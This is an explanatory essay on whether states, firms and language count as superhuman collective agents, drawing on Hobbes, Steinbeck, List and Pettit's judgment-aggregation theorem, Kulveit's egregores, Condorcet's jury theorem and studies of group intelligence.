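# States, firms and language as superhuman collective systems

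## The claim that people already live inside superhuman systems

A collective system, such as a state, firm, market or language, is a pattern of activity that many people carry on together. Such systems can outlast everyone who takes part in them, and they do things that no participant could do alone. No one person can run a tax system, build an airliner or invent English. Some philosophers, novelists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have concluded from this that some collective systems are minds of a sort, or at least goal-seeking machines, and that people have lived inside them for centuries.

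The idea has entered the debate about AI because it seems to offer a precedent. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats organised groups as historical cases in which people created, and tried to control, intelligences that routinely outperform individuals. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. They also argue that language made possible the "cultural ratchet", the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for knowledge that builds up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole. They describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy, and conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.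 The scribe's lack of understanding is not enough to support that conclusion, since a passenger who does not understand a ship's engine is not for that reason less intelligent than the ship.

Put as strongly as its defenders could wish, the claim has four parts:

1. Collective systems are agents, or at least optimisers.
2. They are superhuman, in that they achieve what no individual could.
3. Their ends differ from the ends of the people in them.
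4. Those people cannot easily step outside them.

Any of these can be true without the rest. A good hospital treats the sick better than any single doctor could, and most of its staff want it to. Drivers stuck in a traffic jam cannot get out and do not want to be there, but the jam is not an agent and has no real abilities. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds a hardly menacing version of the claim. The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that Weyl told an audience in November 2025 that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of them have capabilities that people lack on their own. One of his examples was Kaizen, the post-war Japanese practice of giving factory workers selected information about the whole production process so that they could improve their own step in it. Kaizen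 is good evidence that organisations can do more than individuals, but not that their goals differ from those of individuals.

### The basic concepts

In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as having goals and beliefs and choosing its actions accordingly. A dog that carries its lead to the front door is an agent in this sense, because an observer can predict its next move by assuming that it wants a walk and expects to get one by going to the door.

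The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance and distinguished it from two others. Someone taking the physical stance predicts from the laws of nature. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online explainer, gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that a thing will do what its maker built it to do, as people do with an alarm clock. People take the intentional stance when they predict that a friend will carry an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and hates getting wet.

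An optimiser is a process that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure, and it needs no foresight. Suppose a corner shop replaces its slowest-selling biscuit with a new one every month. After a few years the shelf will suit the neighbourhood fairly well, even if the shopkeeper has never thought about local tastes. Emergence requires even less, only that a whole shows some pattern that its parts lack, as when a traffic jam moves backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. So a state or a language can have many emergent properties without pursuing any goal.

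In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks when a group counts as an agent in its own right. Kulveit calls the larger agent a superagent and the agents inside it subagents. At both levels, Kulveit applies Dennett's test of whether it helps to model something as having goals and beliefs. Corporations and ant colonies pass, but a random crowd does not, since an observer does better by thinking about the individuals and how they jostle. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

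According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the philosopher Christian List requires an intentional agent to represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and to be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. List holds that suitably organised firms, courts and states meet this standard, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them as agents. Sceptics accept that the members' agency can add up, but deny that this ever creates an agent in addition to the members.

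A meme is a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as the tune of "Happy Birthday". A memeplex is a group of memes that spread together because they help one another. The tree, carols, presents and dinner of a family Christmas are a memeplex, and a child who learns one usually learns the others.

### From Hobbes to "slow AI"

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than a natural one. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and the laws are its reason and will. Hobbes gives the state agency and superhuman strength, but he does not describe a conflict between its ends and those of its people. In his account, people create the state by covenant for their own protection, and its purpose is to keep them safe.

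The fifth chapter of John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939) is about this conflict. Spokesmen for the landowners come to evict tenant farmers, and a tenant protests that a bank consists only of men. The spokesmen answer that it is "something more than men" and that everyone in the bank may hate what it does, yet it does it anyway. They say it will die without constant profits. Later a tenant asks the driver of the tractor that will flatten his house whom to shoot. The driver traces the orders to the bank, and from the bank to somewhere in the East, then says, "Maybe there's nobody to shoot."

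Steinbeck, though, gives this theory to men who benefit from it. The narrator notes that the men who call the bank a monster take no responsibility for what it does. The tenant replies that men made this thing and so can change it. Later versions of the claim all face the same two doubts: whether calling a system superhuman excuses the people who run it, and whether the system can't be stopped or just hasn't been.

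The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared organisations to automata, calling bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, and that it matters little what the cogs are made of. Wiener feared that both organisations and ordinary machines would give people what they asked for when they had asked for the wrong thing, like the monkey's paw in the horror story that grants a father's wish for money through his son's death.

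By 2010, some people expected a "Singularity", a point at which technology, usually through self-improving AI, would advance too fast for anyone to foresee what came next. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that this had already happened in the industrial revolution and was over by the close of 1918. Shalizi says that all the predicted signs have appeared: unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting change in human life, the end of old limits of space and time, the fusion of people with machines, vast and inhuman systems of information-processing and control, and a drive by those systems to draw in more and more of the world. He identifies the systems as the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, both public and private.

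Shalizi chose the word "drive" deliberately, rejecting "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic. He describes the systems as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", though they calculate without pause, so he claims at most that they are optimisers. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with Shalizi on the subject, takes the same view and adds democracy to the list. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices to explain how such a system can handle more information than any mind could hold. A maker of car batteries does not need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs, and the price sums up a great deal of knowledge that nobody has gathered in one place. Farrell denies that markets, bureaucracies or democracies are intelligent or make choices, and compares their apparent will to the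 moving pointer on a Ouija board. They do have tendencies that no one can easily trace back to particular people's desires, and Farrell finds it impossible to imagine getting rid of them.

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross was less cautious. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, he called corporations "very old, very slow AI's" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British statute let anyone register a company for a fee. He argued that corporations are legal persons with goals and a life cycle. They can replace any employee, much as a body replaces its cells, and can even remove a chief executive who damages them. Their stated goals vary, from making cars to making beer, but they all share the implicit goal of revenue. Stross likened them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything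 it can reach into paperclips because its makers gave it no other aim. A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its stated goal, but sometimes it reshapes its surroundings instead, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour roads over trams.

Cory Doctorow, writing on Boing Boing, shared the view and attributed it to the writer Ted Chiang as well. In his summary of the talk, Doctorow also credits Stross with the idea that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run.

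Stross argues for the hidden goal by pointing out that a company without income goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. This shows that companies must earn enough to survive, but not that they maximise anything, and a firm that covers its costs can pursue other aims. If companies are superhuman agents, most of them are also not very good at surviving. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, largely because companies take each other over.

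### Egregores

Online writers have settled on the word "egregore" for collective systems of this kind. The word comes from the Greek for "wakeful", and in the Greek text of the Book of Enoch it refers to the watchers, a class of angels. Later esoteric writers used it for a group mind that a community's thoughts and feelings create.

Contributors to LessWrong, a forum where self-described rationalists discuss reasoning and the risks of AI, borrowed the word "egregore" but dropped its supernatural meaning. LessWrong's *Egregores*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, applies the word to any group of people whose joint behaviour looks like that of a single creature, with "America" and "Microsoft" as examples. Such a group needs no legal recognition or definite list of members, but it would vanish without people, their habits and their records. The posts under the entry go back to 2017 and include a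 much-discussed 2022 essay by a writer called Valentine. The entry stretches the word a long way, since it also covers Moloch, a nickname for traps in which everyone's best move leaves everyone worse off.

Kulveit's *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores*, a post of November 2025, gives a stricter account. It defines an egregore as the phenotype of a memeplex. A phenotype is the body and behaviour that an organism's genes help to build, so an egregore relates to its ideas roughly as an animal relates to its genome. Some memeplexes, such as the customs of Christmas, spread without producing anything that plans. Others coordinate their carriers so well that the intentional stance becomes useful, and Kulveit then speaks of an agent distributed across many minds. The post's example is an ideology that seems to want things and to act through its adherents. Kulveit wrote with AI-carried egregores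 in mind, but the definitions fit the older kind equally well.

LessWrong's entry compares egregores to predators and parasites, but Kulveit places them on a range from mutualist to parasitic. A mutualist egregore benefits its host, the person who carries it, and the host keeps or gains agency. At the other end, a parasite only harms its host. Parasites that help in some ways but are bad for the host overall fall in between, and are common. An earlier text from Kulveit's research group, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, similarly says that a composite agent can exploit its members, becoming more of an agent while they become less of one. It also points out that such agents compete with each other, as when a team and the company around it both want an employee's loyalty.

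Possession is the extreme case. Kulveit uses the word for a state in which some other process, such as a cult, has hijacked an agent's cognition, so that an observer predicts the agent better by modelling it as a tool. This is Dennett's test again, now applied to the person. A cult member is possessed when the cult's goals help to predict what the member will do and the member's own goals no longer help.

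The scheme usefully separates the question of whether a collective is an agent from the question of whether it is bad for people. But Kulveit gives no way to measure a host's agency, so where any real system falls on the range is a matter of judgement. A regiment, for example, takes many choices away from a soldier and makes new ones possible.

### Why states, firms and language differ

States and firms have members, offices and rules. There are facts about who works for a company and who may sign on its behalf, and a state can declare war, reconsider and make peace. List has this sort of organisation in mind, and these features give some support to the claim that it is an agent. Language, by contrast, has only users. English has no treasury, no head office and nobody who can commit it to anything, and it is hard to name anything we could predict better by attributing beliefs to it. Language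 does have the ratchet that Evans and colleagues describe, so the case for calling it superhuman is much better than the case for calling it an agent. It is unclear whether language has ends that could differ from those of its speakers.

The order changes when the systems are ranked by how easy they are to leave. An employee can resign, though usually only to join another firm. A citizen can sometimes emigrate, but only to another state. A speaker can learn a second language and stop using the first, but can't go back to thinking as if they had never learned to speak.

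## How a group of people can become a single agent

Courts, committees and firms make decisions by rules, and the most familiar rule is majority voting. The most fully developed argument that a group can be an agent starts from a flaw in that rule. Three people who each hold consistent opinions can, by majority vote, give the group opinions that contradict one another. For the group to act sensibly, its members have to resolve the contradiction, and doing so may commit the group to a view that most of them reject.

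### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit took up Kornhauser and Sager's example and showed how general the problem is. Under the law in the example, a defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges agree about the law but disagree about the facts.

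| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Are damages due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority verdicts in the bottom row are inconsistent. By majority, there was a contract, the defendant broke it, and the defendant owes nothing. This happens because different judges make up the two "yes" majorities, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

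The court can resolve the difficulty in two ways. If the judges vote only on damages, the defendant pays nothing. If they vote on the two questions of fact and then apply the law to the results, the defendant pays, although two of the three judges think that no damages are due. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about damages would then predict the wrong verdict.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group whose members reason together from shared grounds. It can also develop over time. In one of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, but a majority of members may dislike what follows from the earlier votes.

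### Why a better voting rule does not help

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for another rule. List and Pettit proved that none will do, provided that the group has at least two members and must judge two separate propositions as well as the claim that both are true. They ask three things of the rule:

- It must work for every combination of opinions that consistent people might hold.
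- It must treat members equally, so that only the number of people on each side matters and never who they are.
- It must treat propositions equally. The group's view on each one may depend only on what members think about that one, and in the same way every time.

The results must also be rational. The group must accept either a proposition or its denial, never both, and must accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. No rule meets all these demands.

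The three judges are enough to show why. Two of them support each of the claims "there was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "these are not both true". A rule that treats people and propositions equally must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the court must accept that the first two claims are both true, since it has to take one side or the other. This implies that there was a contract, which the court has rejected. Larger courts with an odd number of judges have the same problem. With an even number, the judges can split equally over whether both facts are true, and the rule must then accept both answers or neither.

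A group can escape the problem only by giving up one of the demands. The least drastic option is to rely on the problematic combinations of opinion not arising. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent, so the majority's opinions are consistent too. Discussion sometimes brings members' opinions into this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

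A group can also drop equality between members and let one person decide. List and Pettit see a mild form of this in companies, where directors have authority to keep the company's commitments coherent and shareholders can revolt if the directors do it badly. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) reports a later result by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees which suggests that a group gains little by giving up equality alone. If the other demands stay in place, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group's opinions are always those of one fixed member.

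Requiring more than a bare majority works better, but it can leave the group unable to decide. In the court's case, a threshold above two-thirds rules out contradiction, because any three majorities of that size must share at least one member, who would have to hold the contradictory opinions personally. But with three judges, "more than two-thirds" means all of them, and the judges in the table aren't unanimous on anything, so the court would never reach a verdict. List and Pettit also consider letting the group contradict itself, or letting it ignore what follows from its own views, and reject both because such opinions can hardly guide action.

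List thinks the most promising approach is to stop treating every proposition separately. The group might vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, as the court does when it applies the law to decide the question of damages. Or it might choose the consistent set of opinions closest overall to those of its members. In the court's case, this produces a three-way tie between the judges' own positions, so the court would still need a tie-breaking rule.

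These methods can be manipulated. Whoever decides which questions count as premises, or the order in which the group takes them, can change the result, and so can an insincere voter. Suppose Judge 1 thinks that there was a contract but that the defendant did not break it. If the court deduces its verdict from the premises, Judge 1 can insincerely vote that there was no contract, and the defendant will be found not liable.

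### From consistent opinions to an agent

This voting result bears on agency when a group has purposes that it must pursue over time. A party that promises lower taxes, higher defence spending and no cuts elsewhere will struggle to govern and to tell its own members what it stands for. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that groups with declared purposes are bound to deal with the dilemma by imposing reason on the group as a whole, not only on each member. He calls such groups "social integrates" and concludes that they are intentional subjects, and even institutional persons.

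*Redundant Group Agency* (Moen, 2019), a critique of List and Pettit's position, explains their reasoning. List and Pettit accept Dennett's predictive test and do not believe in a group soul, since they hold that a group is nothing more than its members, organised in a certain way. But they argue that an observer who wants to predict a court's decisions has to follow the court's own reasoning, because on some questions it departs from what most of the judges think.

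A company that does whatever its founder wants can be consistent without being an agent in this sense, because all its views are the founder's. The same is true of a group that always follows the same faction. List and Pettit's argument therefore works best for organisations that spread their decisions among many people and still keep their commitments consistent.

Pettit prefers a less mechanical way than a voting rule to keep a group's judgements consistent. The members vote, look at the results together and, if they find a contradiction, discuss which judgement to give up. Some then vote against their private opinion so that the group can hold a coherent position. Committee members often do this. A member who opposed last year's policy will say "given what we have already decided" and argue from that policy as if it were their own.

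In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) deny that the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem can naturally be read as a description of how groups behave. This is a fair warning against finding group agents everywhere, as List and Pettit's later work encourages readers to do. The objection does less damage to the theorem itself, because List and Pettit say that groups that function well must break at least one of the conditions. The theorem doesn't show how a particular group does this, so finding out requires studying the group.

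### Agents made of agents

In List and Pettit's model, the judges' opinions determine the court's opinion, but the court cannot influence its judges. Real organisations, however, spend a good deal of effort on changing the people in them.

Kulveit studies what he calls hierarchical agency, meaning agents composed of other agents. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* calls almost all of game theory "horizontal". Horizontal theory describes players on the same level, such as two firms or two countries, and gives exact meanings to words like threat, cooperation and defection. Kulveit and his colleagues know of no equally good "vertical" theory for a superagent and its subagents.

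When a team and its company compete for an employee's loyalty, a game theorist could treat them as rival players. This leaves out that the team is part of the company and that both act through the same employees. The employee belongs to both, and they are competing over what that employee will want.

Cults are a harder case. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview with Filan, Kulveit points out that cult members, despite the agency they have lost, will say they approve of what they are doing if asked. What each member wants will match what the cult wants. Under a theory that takes people's wants as given, a cult therefore has no internal conflict and may even count as an unusually harmonious group.

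Kulveit told Filan that existing theories each cover only part of the problem. Social choice theory, the field to which List and Pettit's theorem belongs, describes influence in one direction, from individuals to a collective result. That result is usually a different sort of thing from the individuals, such as a contract, though this is less true of List and Pettit's version, in which a judge and a court both have a set of judgements. Models of markets have influence in both directions, because traders and prices affect each other. But the traders in these models can only buy and sell, not persuade one another or make private deals, and the weaker ones may go bankrupt.

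Kulveit wants a theory in which the superagent and its parts are the same kind of object, so that the same mathematics would apply again one level up. The theory should be able to express the idea that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. It should also cover good cases, such as a family that acts as a unit and makes each member more capable, and cases where the parts take back so much agency that the whole falls apart. Kulveit hopes to build on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce the gap between what a brain predicts and what it senses. He calls the project a moonshot and does not claim to have the formalism yet.

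A reviewer of the proposal on LessWrong was not convinced that the hierarchical framing matters much. The reviewer agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but thought a simpler approach might settle it. Under this approach, a choice is intentional if it is the single best choice for some set of beliefs and some goal. If two players each decide by tossing a fair coin, they may each have a good reason, such as keeping an opponent from guessing their next move. But the pair has no intention, because whatever joint result someone might want, choosing it outright would work at least as well as leaving it to two coins. If both players choose heads, the pair can count as having a goal.

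The sketch shows that no theory of levels is needed to ask whether a group is an agent. It does not help with the cult, because a cult easily passes the reviewer's test and Kulveit is worried about what has happened to its members. The hierarchical framing is useful only in that case.

### The case that only people act

Methodological individualists hold that only people act, and that a proper explanation of what a group does must ultimately rest on what individuals believe, want and do. This position fits common sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, the dominant view in the philosophical circles it surveys has been that beliefs and intentions belong to individual minds or brains, which groups do not appear to have.

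List and Pettit can reply that a group doesn't need a brain to be an agent, because Dennett's test is about prediction, not anatomy. Individualists with better arguments therefore accept the test but deny that groups pass it. Moen says that members often care more about some questions than others, so they misreport their opinions on the questions they care less about to win on the others. The group then forms beliefs that no sensible agent would form on the evidence. An observer can quickly explain these beliefs by looking at the members, but will be puzzled if they treat the group as an agent.

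Flanagan (2017) reads List and Pettit as assuming, without saying so, that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting. Flanagan argues that this assumption is false and that, without it, the results about voting imply that group agency, unlike a person's, is non-rational. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with Tomasello's research on how humans evolved the ability to align their intentions. If that ability explains enough of what groups do, there may be no need to posit group agents as well.

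Farrell and Shalizi also deny that institutions have intentions, but they don't think the focus should be on individuals either. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they draw on Herbert Simon, who worked on both administration and early AI. Simon held that people cannot take in enough of a complicated world to find the best course of action, so they settle for one that is good enough and build institutions to help them. Those institutions rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, summaries that keep a few features of something complicated and discard the rest. Prices, census categories and the boxes on a form are all coarse-grainings. Even macaques have them, since a troop that exchanges signals of submission arrives at a rough shared idea of who would beat whom in a fight, and no monkey has to remember every past encounter.

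The details a summary leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poorer batch to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt that the owners were stealing from them, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. An outsider might say that the grading system served the elevator owners' interests, but it would be strange to add that the system wanted them to win.

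Farrell and Shalizi conclude that markets and bureaucracies "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality", though people often speak of them as if they had minds. Their best evidence about bureaucracies comes from Simon's studies of how officials work. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and its officials had no formula for trading one off against the other. In such organisations people at every level keep revising both the goals and the means. This is a problem for the view that a bureaucracy is a single mind with a single plan, but less of a problem for List and Pettit, since individual people also have conflicting aims and still count as agents. Dennett's test is whether the conflicts make the organisation's behaviour too erratic to predict from its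 stated aims.

### One decision by one firm

List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company in which three employees represent the rest. The three must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
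|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three workers oppose the sacrifice, but the firm must still make it if it votes on the reasons and then draws the conclusion from the results. On List and Pettit's view, the firm now believes three things that together justify buying the guard, although no worker believes all three. Someone who knows this can explain the purchase and predict the firm's later choices. For instance, if a cheaper guard of the same quality appears, the firm should want that one.

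An individualist will doubt that the purchase would happen. Three owners who all dislike a plan are unlikely to go through with it just because a procedure they are free to change requires it. Even if they keep the procedure, Worker 1 can stop the purchase by insincerely claiming that the danger is slight. The firm's official belief will then be that the danger is not serious, although two of its three workers think it is. This is a small example of Moen's objection, which is a good one against any claim that the firm forms its beliefs as a reasonable agent would, but weaker against the claim that the firm acts on its beliefs once it has them. If the firm then cancels its safety training because the minutes record no serious danger, its false belief predicts its behavior very well.

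Farrell and Shalizi would look at the form on which the workers vote. It reduces three complicated opinions to three boxes, which someone chose. Suppose that person had merged the first two questions into one: "Is there a serious danger that this guard would prevent?" Workers 1 and 2 would now say no, so the majority would say no and the firm would keep its pay rise. Nobody's opinion would have changed, and the two forms are logically equivalent. On this view, saying what the firm believes explains little, because its "belief" depends on how someone divided up the questions.

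Applying Kulveit's approach means looking at the years after the vote. The firm might start hiring people who do not mind a pay cut, or persuade its current workers that a good colleague would not complain. Eventually everyone would vote yes, and the table of votes would no longer contain a contradiction. In List and Pettit's model, this would count as the members reaching agreement. To tell whether it was agreement or something closer to a cult, one would need to know how the workers came to change their minds.

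Evidence could decide between these views, at least for a particular firm. Two forecasters could try to predict the firm's next ten decisions, one using only its minutes, rules and stated aims, and the other using only its members' private opinions and interests. If the first forecaster did better, and still did so after half the workforce had changed, it would be reasonable to call the firm an agent. If the second did better, the individualists would have the stronger argument, since Moen holds that the intentional stance is justified only where it predicts better than any alternative.

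Rewording the form would test Farrell and Shalizi's view. If equivalent wordings produced opposite decisions and nobody minded, the firm would be processing information without holding a position of its own. If someone in a meeting objected that the new decision contradicted the old one, and the others felt obliged to resolve the contradiction, the firm would have the capacity that List and Pettit's argument requires.

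In most real firms, the minutes would probably do well on routine matters, where few people care enough to vote tactically, and badly when jobs or large sums are at stake.

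## Where collectives outperform individuals and where they do not

A firm can have beliefs and aims of its own and still be bad at most of what it attempts. Whether a collective system counts as superhuman depends on the task. A supermarket chain serves more customers in a day than a shopkeeper could in a lifetime, but it may need six months to agree on a new logo, which the shopkeeper could choose in an hour.

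### Faster, more or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on them, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and improves when it gains more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, much as people can do work that other animals can't.

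Firms and states do not have the first kind, speed. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. Organisations are often slower than their members. The reading-group guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retailer. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could. The company contributes only what it worked out beforehand, such as the procedures that put an employee near the door. It probably planned those over months or years, and better than one person would have.

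Organisations come closest to the second kind. AISafety.info's examples are designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Both require someone to split the work into pieces that one person can handle. But Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any that exist, so no current firm or state qualifies.

Having many people also lets an organisation work on a project for longer than any one person could, an advantage that Bostrom's scheme doesn't list separately. In 1857 the Philological Society of London proposed what became the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Volunteers across the English-speaking world read more books than any one person could have, and posted in quotations on slips of paper. The editors finished the first edition in 1928, thirteen years after the death of James Murray, the best known of them.

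The claim that organisations are superhuman is weakest on quality. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run this thought experiment, and it overstates how much Einstein worked alone, since he learned the geometry he needed from a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Still, it is hard to say how the ten thousand would divide up the work.

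The members of a group could each propose a theory, and the group could keep the best one. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten ideas will then score about 123 on average, the best of a hundred about 138 and the best of a thousand about 149, so each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. A thousand people will still routinely produce an idea that one person would have less than once in a thousand attempts. But this method will never produce an idea that none of them could have had, and the group gains nothing unless it can tell which idea is best.

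Something similar may have happened in science. One commenter on the reading-group guide counted significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep up with one another's work. A physicist replied that scientists make the easy discoveries first. The first experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel Prize and needed little more than a sample and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment required a stack of several materials, smooth on every surface. A third commenter noted that both explanations fit the data.

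### When a majority knows more than its members

Groups often have to pick the right answer from those already on offer, and here numbers can help a great deal. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each is right with the same probability, p, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

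P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to be a majority. If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any single member.

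If p, each person's chance of being right, is above one half, adding people brings the majority's chance of being right ever closer to 100%, but if p is below one half, adding people lowers it. For example, a majority of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 2% of the time.

The assumption of independence rarely holds. A secret ballot does not ensure independence, because people who never speak to each other can still make mistakes for the same reasons (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). They may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same hot courtroom.

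Copying a shared signal can make a group less accurate. Suppose that on half of all occasions, every member of a group of 101 copies one signal, such as a newspaper's recommendation, which is right 60% of the time. On the other occasions, the members judge independently and the group is right 98% of the time. Overall, the group is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% = 79% of the time.

| Group size | Majority right, if members judge independently | Majority right, if all copy one signal half the time |
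|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Once this group has 101 members, adding another million would improve it by about one percentage point. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that does not rely on the usual independence assumption, and they conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". An electorate or a large committee can therefore be wiser than its average member but still far from infallible. Voting also only chooses between answers that somebody has already thought of, just as a jury decides whether a suspect found by a detective is guilty.

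### What experiments on groups have found

AI Impacts lists several experiments comparing groups with individuals, most of them from before 1960. The groups usually did better. In 1932 Shaw gave logical and verbal problems to people working alone and in fours. The groups solved them much more often, and on the hardest problems it was mostly other members who caught a person's wrong suggestions. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers can work on different clues at once, whereas someone making a crossword has to fit every word to the others.

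These experiments show that a group tends to beat a typical individual, which is a much weaker result than beating the best one. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this general intelligence, or *g*. It typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in individuals' test scores. Woolley and her colleagues looked for an equivalent in groups, which they called *c*.

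Two studies tested 699 people working in groups. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. They then played draughts against a computer. A single factor, *c*, explained 43% of the variation between groups, and the next largest factor explained 18%. A group's score on *c* predicted its result at draughts with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither the members' average intelligence nor that of the cleverest member predicted the result significantly. The second study, of 152 groups with two to five members each, gave similar results. Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

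The critics doubt that *c* exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that participants who made little effort had inflated even that small share, since a group that isn't trying will do badly at everything. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task. In a subset of 366 groups, the correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.06, which seems to favour *c*, although earlier reviews of much more research had put it at 0.28. Rowe and his colleagues also noticed that every attempt to reproduce *c* by Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part.

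*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor best, ahead of the members' individual skill. Woolley co-wrote this larger analysis, so it does not settle the worry about independence. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed a dataset of the same size, and its best model had three narrower factors: memory, attention and reasoning.

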